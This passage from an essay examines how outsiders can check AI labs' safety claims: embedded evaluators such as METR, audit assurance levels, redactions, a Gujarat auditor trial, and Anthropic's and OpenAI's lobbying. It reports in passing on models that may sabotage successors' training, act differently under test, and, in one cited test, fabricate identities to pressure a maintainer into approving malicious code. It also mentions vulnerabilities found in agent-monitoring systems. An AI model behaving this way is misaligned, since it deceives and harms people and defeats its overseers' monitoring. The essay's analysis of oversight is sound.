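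But securities law protects investors against false statements and does not protect the public when a company breaks a promise. If Anthropic had sincerely intended in 2023 to pause and changed its mind in 2026, it would not have lied. Shareholders can sue over money they lost because of a misleading statement, but not over harm a model did to strangers. Now that the company's shares trade publicly, its essays and blog posts can also lead to lawsuits, but investors suing over them must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

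Courts tend to dismiss general claims, such as "safety is our top priority", as statements that no reasonable investor would rely on. This gives lawyers a reason to replace "we will pause" with "we aim to pause". A lab that publishes an exact claim, such as the date by which a named safeguard will cover every model it sells, gives up some of this legal protection, which an insincere lab has less reason to do.

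## Letting outsiders check

Most safety promises are as hard to check as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the important events happen inside the company. A third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or checks its safety claims, can investigate on outsiders' behalf. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator too, and how much they should trust it depends on the terms of the check.

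Somebody has to decide who picks the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, who may cut the report, and who acts on the findings. Older industries have made these choices in different ways:

| | Financial audit of a listed US company | Inspection of a US nuclear plant | METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker? | A committee of the company's board | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Anthropic |
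| Who pays? | The company | The commission, which charges the plants fees | METR's donors; Anthropic gives METR free use of its models |
| What may the checker see? | Whatever it needs to give an opinion on the accounts | Any part of the plant, without warning | What Anthropic agrees to show |
| Who may cut the report? | Nobody may rewrite the auditor's opinion | The commission, mainly for security reasons | Anthropic can remove any non-public information |
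| Who acts on the findings? | Shareholders, lenders and the securities regulator | The commission, which can shut the plant | Anthropic |

Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators is borrowed from nuclear plants, where inspectors work permanently on site. So far the AI companies have let evaluators work inside their offices without giving them the powers a nuclear inspector has.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

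Until recently, outside testers usually had a short time with a finished model. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran a few tests before publishing a summary on September 1, 2026. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR explains all this in a note on independence, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed any sentences. The right to edit goes further than ordinary redaction rights, which let a company remove information from an evaluator's report.

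Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model just before release is too late. The company may already have used the model internally for months, during which a model with bad aims could have sabotaged its successor's training. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

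Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument. The argument is still sound, because nobody can tell from a finished model whether an employee switched off a monitor six months ago.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently evaluated" can describe ten days of testing or several months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for deep audits, tries to make the difference visible. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, led the work, and some of his many co-authors belong to METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might carry out such audits. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels:

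| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the leading companies |
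| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a lab says that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At the first level, an auditor might read the lab's description of the monitor and test it on one system. At the second, she could interview engineers and compare the monitor's logs with other company records. By the fourth, she would have to detect whether the lab was running agents on computers it had never mentioned, which nobody can do yet. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR wrote that its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

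METR's later work inside Anthropic probably reached part of the second level, since METR saw a lot of private data. But the work addressed a narrow set of questions and relied on records that Anthropic supplied.

The proposal would also make audit findings expire when the facts behind them change. This matters for a lab that trains a stronger model every few months, because each new model can make an earlier report misleading.

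### The pledge to let evaluators in

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei says the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and commits Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals do. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

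Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, with more than 100 signatories. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was among them, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Besides the rules on ownership and retaliation, the signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. They also ask that evaluators publish their methods, their findings, and the terms of their access to the company.

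Anthropic announced its arrangements on October 15. It gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The choice of Accenture is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other business. Accenture formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude, so it could lose sales if it reported a finding that made Claude less attractive to customers.

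OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he says the program falls short of Altman's pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Almost any contract with an evaluator would satisfy the accord, but Altman's pledge was specific enough for critics to notice within days that the program fell short of it.

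Evaluators disagree about what they should do once inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove the company's safety claims. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, objects that most of these claims are too vague to verify. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) proposes that evaluators investigate as scientists do and publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators were competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

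Both approaches are useful. An evaluator can verify a claim that a monitor covers all internal use, but no one has a settled method for verifying that a model won't try to escape human control. Outsiders need Cotra's kind of evidence for questions like the second one, and redactions are most harmful on those questions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest published investigation of this kind took place at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to know whether the company's AI was improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers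 and AI use.

Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, but could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR did learn when each model became available to most Anthropic staff. Outsiders can't learn this date from public launches, and it matters because an unreleased model may already be helping to build the next one.

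Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain:

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
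| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about how to do the analysis, including which models to count. Quoting "1.5 to 2.8" alone therefore makes the result look more certain than it is. METR's broader judgment also draws on private evidence.

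METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but found that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because an engineer who finishes her code in an hour may still have to wait a week for a training run.

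METR's second report that day compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

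Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its own central estimate, so it was not a lie. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3 rather than 1.97. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out, which is the clearest benefit of giving METR access.

### What a redacted report can tell outsiders

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment without METR's agreement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended on those redactions. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

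The right to disclose redactions lets readers tell a report that was thin to begin with from one that the company cut. A company that deletes the evidence for an alarming finding has to accept a public note that evidence is missing.

The November assessment gives outsiders METR's conclusion, its range of uncertainty, the public part of its reasoning, and where the hidden evidence mattered. Outsiders can't judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, see why some team members disagreed, or tell whether Anthropic had relevant records that METR didn't know to ask for. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

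Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through METR's assessment, on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion, so the cancellation doesn't show that the answer was embarrassing. But an outside check would have made Anthropic's own published figures on its computing use more credible. If a company can cancel part of an assessment after work has begun, it can avoid the questions that are going badly. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the list of questions at the start and requiring the evaluator to publish any later change.

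Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. This explanation is plausible, since rivals would benefit from knowing which methods were working, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A lab worried about a dangerous race would make the same redactions as one worried about its market share.

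The subject of an assessment affects how much a company wants to hide. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of misalignment risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from what it notes, none of the companies withheld information important to METR's conclusions. METR was studying whether AI agents might act against their developers, which reveals fewer trade secrets than a study of how fast research is going. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive.

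Some people could read the redacted evidence without helping Anthropic's rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving unredacted reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Redactions could also expire. If AI methods go out of date as fast as the labs say, Anthropic could probably publish much of the October evidence in a year or two, and outsiders could then check whether METR had summarized it fairly. An evaluator who knew this would happen would have another reason to be careful.

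### The case against METR as a check

Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* four days after Amodei's pledge, and answered no. Gyges cites the social ties, and also argues that METR is too small and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a tiny fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges also points out that the free tokens METR accepts are the main product the labs sell, and may be worth millions of dollars. Unlike bank supervisors, who work for the government and have legal authority, METR's staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

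Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie meant to sabotage real regulation. The comparison is bad, but Gyges's essay offers no evidence of what Amodei intended.

The objection about size is partly right. An auditor can check samples, so it doesn't need as many people as the company it audits. But the November assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for eleven weeks) to address two questions. If a thorough check of one lab meant ten such assessments a year, it would need about six full-time people. Five labs would need thirty, which is nearly all of METR's staff, including its accounting staff. METR can grow, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but a field with one main evaluator would still be fragile.

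The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published about Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the report's reliance on a staff survey, citing the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. In November METR said Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

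An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have published none of this. Anthropic also let METR back in after the criticism in May, with more access than before, which is some evidence that it tolerates unwelcome findings. But the three findings are not equally strong evidence. Showing that a company's reasoning was poor can only embarrass it. Reporting, two weeks before a company sells shares, that its AI is improving twice as fast as it used to may be unwelcome to the public but attractive to investors. METR also accepted the August report's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was low.

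Companies can revoke the access they give outside evaluators, and nobody has a good solution to this problem. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic could reduce this worry by publishing the date METR's access ends and promising to explain any decision not to renew it.

METR can't force a company to fix the problems it finds, either. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

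METR provides useful information about Anthropic, but it is a poor substitute for a regulator. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors overstated what METR can do. METR itself once asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

A randomized trial in India provides the best evidence on how auditors' honesty depends on how they are chosen and paid. The state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

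Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and left about half under the old rules. For the others, they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same flat fee.
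- Independent engineers returned to some factories and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports showed only 7% of factories breaking the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed 59% breaking it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which is where an auditor would put an invented number. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

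Average emissions from factories in the reformed group then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Some auditors worked under both systems. They reported more truthfully under the new one, where their income no longer depended on the factory, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The trial doesn't show which change had the most effect, because the researchers introduced most of them at once. Random assignment, for example, might have achieved little if nobody had rechecked the readings. The old auditors were also mostly falsifying simple measurements, and no one has caught an AI evaluator doing anything similar. In AI, the greater danger is that a friendly evaluator will choose an easy test or describe an uncertain result favorably.

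### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies, which removes one of the pressures on auditors in Gujarat's old system. But the company still chooses the evaluator and decides whether to invite it back, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants next year's fee.

Pooled funding would help most with the evaluators' dependence on donors, many of whom hold AI shares. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from that company alone, close to what METR raised in its best six months. But if the companies controlled the fund, they could deny money to an evaluator that criticized them without any single company taking the blame. The fund's managers would have to be independent, and the fee would have to be compulsory so that a company that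 disliked its evaluators couldn't stop paying.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories that needed the same measurements, while AI has only a handful of frontier labs and perhaps a dozen capable evaluators with different specialties. Drawing lots between a biosecurity group and a group that studies deceptive models would make no sense. A new evaluator also needs weeks to learn a lab's systems, and each additional group with access could leak secrets.

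A limited version could still work. An independent body could approve several evaluators for each kind of risk, exclude those with conflicts of interest, and pick one of the rest at random for each assignment. A lab could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, but it doesn't go as far as random assignment.

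Governments could also do the testing themselves. Civil servants don't depend on a lab for income, and a law could give them access that no company could withdraw. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models. Anthropic says that in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. But government institutes have trouble keeping expert staff, and governments can have their own motives. An American agency that tested Claude while the administration was fighting Anthropic over military contracts would have had to convince outsiders that its findings weren't part of the fight. Publishing its evidence would help, as it does for private evaluators.

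Financial auditing combines these approaches. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud scandal in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body would need legal backing, because labs can refuse strict audits if auditing is voluntary.

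Repeat checks are the part of the Gujarat reform that AI companies could adopt without waiting for a law. Anthropic could let a second group, chosen by someone else, read the evidence that METR saw and write its own conclusion before reading METR's. A few more people would see the company's secrets, under the same confidentiality agreement. If the two groups agreed, outsiders would have a better reason to trust a conclusion they can't check. If one group found an acceleration of 1.3 and the other found 3, outsiders would learn how much the answer depends on who is judging.

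## Policy advocacy by organizations that stand to gain

AI labs can refuse strict audits as long as auditing is voluntary, so Anthropic and many safety nonprofits have asked for laws that would make such audits mandatory. Outsiders can't tell from the request alone whether a company that asks for regulation wants to protect the public or wants rules that its competitors can't afford to follow.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers wanted to sell illegal liquor when the legal shops were closed. The Baptists' support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. An AI lab can have both kinds of motive at once, since the same employee may fear AI and own shares that would rise if a law kept rivals out.

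Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives an old example of regulatory capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

A law can still be good if its supporters profit from it, just as closing bars on Sundays may have reduced drinking whatever the bootleggers wanted. But outsiders can learn something about an organization's motives from the details of what it asks for:

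1. Does the proposal bind its author, or only require what the author already does?
2. Does it burden smaller rivals more?
3. Does it replace stricter rules?
4. Did the author support it when that was unpopular?

The burden on rivals depends largely on who is exempt. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a $100 million startup. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing, and the smallest company covered by the law pays 4% of its revenue.

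### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and undergo outside audits. Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. Its main objection was that the bill would have given the state power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators then narrowed that power and dropped a planned agency for frontier models. On August 21, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still disliked several provisions, including whistleblower protections that it considered too broad. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

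SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic and, as the company noted in its letter on the bill, largely exempted smaller developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, so even lukewarm support set Anthropic apart from its main competitors. But the changes Anthropic asked for weakened the bill. A cynical lab that expected a veto might also have written a cautious letter of support, since it would have looked responsible while giving up little.

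Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's conduct in a long reply to a critic in December 2026. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes the full text. Amodei says he believed the original bill had no chance unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, wrote several alternative versions himself, and telephoned the governor. He also says an investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill completely. Outsiders have only Amodei's word for most of this, though the legislators and staff he dealt with could confirm some of it.

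Anthropic wrote in its 2024 letter that detailed rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, once people knew which safety practices worked. About two years later, it proposed its Advanced AI Framework, which included mandatory testing and a way for the government to block releases. If Anthropic had cited the immaturity of the science only as an excuse to oppose detailed rules, it would probably have found another excuse by then.

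### SB 53

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer federal rules. It was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

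Anthropic had to change little to comply with SB 53 because it already published the kind of safety framework the bill requires. Legislators had also softened the bill with amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and let companies keep risk assessments of their internal models confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

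Amodei says that Anthropic earlier wrote a stronger draft, and that the bill's authors compromised to persuade at least one other large company not to oppose the bill. Anthropic could support this account by publishing the dated draft. The explanation is plausible, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

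Anthropic's support did it more political harm. In a June 2025 *New York Times* essay, described in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei had opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. In October David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. Amodei replied by stressing how often he agreed with the administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). The accusation nonetheless appeared in a draft executive order. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes its complaint that "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" had incited state laws like California's.

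A lab that cared only about money would have had good reason to stay quiet while the federal government was attacking state AI laws, so a lab's support for SB 53 during that period is better evidence of its motives than the bill's modest requirements suggest.

### The draft federal bill

Anthropic's record looks worse in the federal bill it circulated in 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Politico published a leaked draft on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed that it was showing the text to lawmakers. The 37-page draft was marked as last edited on September 29.

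According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and contains a $500 million revenue test. The biggest labs would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Department of Commerce would enforce the law and could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model for an initial 45 days, but only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage.

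In return, states would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluations. They would keep their laws on matters such as privacy and child safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House had introduced in July:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
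|---|---|---|
| Who can be an evaluator? | Evaluators certify themselves | Evaluators must meet standards and get a license |
| Does it override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk? | Yes | No |
| How well does it cover company security, escaped models and automated AI research? | Better | Worse |

The draft would have bound Anthropic, and its revenue test offered some protection to small companies. A serious weakness was that it would have replaced stricter rules. Illinois and New York had also passed frontier AI laws, and Hashim expected stronger state laws soon. The draft would have overridden all of these, and it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Congress would have had to pass another law to make the rules stricter.

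Letting evaluators certify themselves would also recreate the problem in Gujarat, where auditors competed for clients who preferred lenient auditors. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that AI evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost $3 billion, and the model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the suspension is clearly worthwhile. The judge would hear about the danger from the Commerce Department, but the law would require her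 to consider only the $3 billion. She might also decide that a 2% chance was not an imminent threat.

A bill can override state law for reasons other than industry capture. A single strong national rule could protect people in states that have no law, and some members of Congress won't vote for federal regulation without an override. The FRONTIER Act also included one. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had already judged that another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, had the best federal safety rules so far but would do more harm than good because its override was so broad. Anthropic was asking for a similar trade, federal safety rules in return for an override, and its rules were weaker in several places.

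### How Anthropic explained it

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's framework as a bill, that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that its harm thresholds came from California law. He promised to narrow the override to better match the framework. He also defended the role of the courts as a safeguard against abuse, and compared it to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces.

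Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are limited while an AI catastrophe might be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. Hashim had a related explanation: Anthropic was trying to protect itself from the government because the administration had already punished it. That motive would be understandable, but it would still be a second interest influencing what Anthropic proposed for everyone.

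In his December reply, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a complete bill, and its override of state law was too broad. He said he had not read the text because Anthropic wasn't seriously trying to pass it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he also said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

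Amodei also argued that a proposal that sounds lenient can be strict in practice. He wrote that an agency that can block any model at will doesn't have to follow a careful process and may approve models too easily, while one that must justify itself in court tends to be more rigorous. This is a reasonable argument for making officials explain their decisions, but it doesn't show why the court should have to weigh the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of allowing it.

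The explanation is least convincing on consistency. According to 凤凰网, Amodei said that Anthropic advocates exactly the same things in private as in public. But he and Cimino both conceded that the private text went further than the public framework in overriding state law, a change that would have spared the company from stricter state rules. A hurried team could have made that mistake honestly, and one draft is weak evidence of a hidden agenda. Still, the public found out only because someone leaked the document. If a lab published any legislative text on the day it sent it to Congress, outsiders could check whether it matched the lab's public position.

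### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Most employees don't negotiate with regulators, and many own shares that could lose value if AI progress slowed. Regulatory capture is therefore a poor explanation for the letter, although employees of a leading lab could gain if the government slowed that lab's rivals.

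In September, Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. In November, he outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a power to hold back dangerous models. The speed limit might require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

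These proposals would bind Anthropic more than most companies, because it is among the leaders and its AI research is accelerating. It has also begun to follow some of them voluntarily. The proposals were unpopular with the people who would have to enact them, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside the company. But employees in Amodei's own industry had published their letter six weeks before his first essay, so he was not early.

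The effect of a waiting period on rivals depends on how Congress writes it. Suppose Anthropic builds a powerful model in January and a rival builds an equally good one in April. If every lab that reaches that level has to wait three months before using its model for research, Anthropic can start in April and the rival in July, so Anthropic keeps its lead. If the wait applies only to models stronger than any that already exist, the rival doesn't have to wait, and both can start in April. Anthropic would lose its lead under this second version, so supporting it would be much better evidence of the company's motives than supporting the first.

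Amodei has also changed his position on state law. He now says federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. Outsiders can compare that statement with the bills Anthropic supports in 2027.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who left his White House post in March 2026 but still chairs a council of presidential advisers, answered the September essay within a day or so. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he said the companies could most easily avoid superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to create it. He told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wanted to restrain them through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than through an approval process.

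The charge is powerful because it holds even if Amodei is sincere. The leading labs are asking the government to help them agree on how fast each will move, which competitors are normally not allowed to do. They want audits whose costs large companies can easily absorb. The evaluators would come from a small network with ties to the labs' investors and staff. Erickson adds that Meta, which gives away models that trail the best ones by only about four months, has the most to lose. If new rules made it harder to release such models, customers would have fewer free alternatives to Claude and ChatGPT.

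Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more pro-regulation position. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but objects that Anthropic always seems to propose rules that help it, such as making everyone adopt the audits it already has. He also says Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share offering.

Amodei says he read economic research on regulatory capture while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics make little sense when they apply the idea to AI. His best evidence is that the other large companies, by his account, hated SB 1047 far more than they hate most legislation. If safety rules protected big AI companies from competition, those companies should have welcomed the bill. This is a good argument against the claim that such rules help large labs in general, but a weaker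 one against the claim that they help Anthropic in particular, because a lab that already does most of what a law requires gains when its rivals have to catch up.

Sacks advises slowing down without help, and proponents can answer with Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. The company's six-week training delay shows that a lab can manage a short delay by itself, but a long pause would be much harder. Sacks is right to be suspicious of an agreement between competitors, but Congress could set a speed limit itself instead of letting the companies negotiate one. The legislation Amodei outlined in November could work that way.

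Erickson criticizes the September essay for omitting liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. The criticism is fair to the essay but not to the company's whole record. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic praised SB 1047 for making labs share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and Cimino said the company's draft federal bill preserved state courts' common law on liability. Liability can't entirely replace prevention, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

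The charge of self-interest is strongest against Anthropic's attempt to override state laws and any request to let labs set limits among themselves, and weakest against rules that apply only to the largest developers and that an independent agency can tighten. Anthropic's critics also have financial interests. Sacks is a technology investor, and other investors in AI companies would lose money if regulation slowed the industry.

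### OpenAI's lobbying and its subpoenas

OpenAI has also asked for regulation in general while opposing specific rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. The next month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as automatically high-risk. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, saying Congress should regulate frontier AI. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws, when no comparable federal law existed. A company risks little by offering to accept federal rules when Congress is unlikely to pass any.

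In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project. Many of the nonprofits had criticized the restructuring, and OpenAI suspected that Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was secretly behind some of the opposition.

Calvin, then Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. OpenAI wanted to know about Musk's involvement in Encode and its funding. It also demanded Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group to identify the journalists, congressional offices and others it had talked to about the restructuring.

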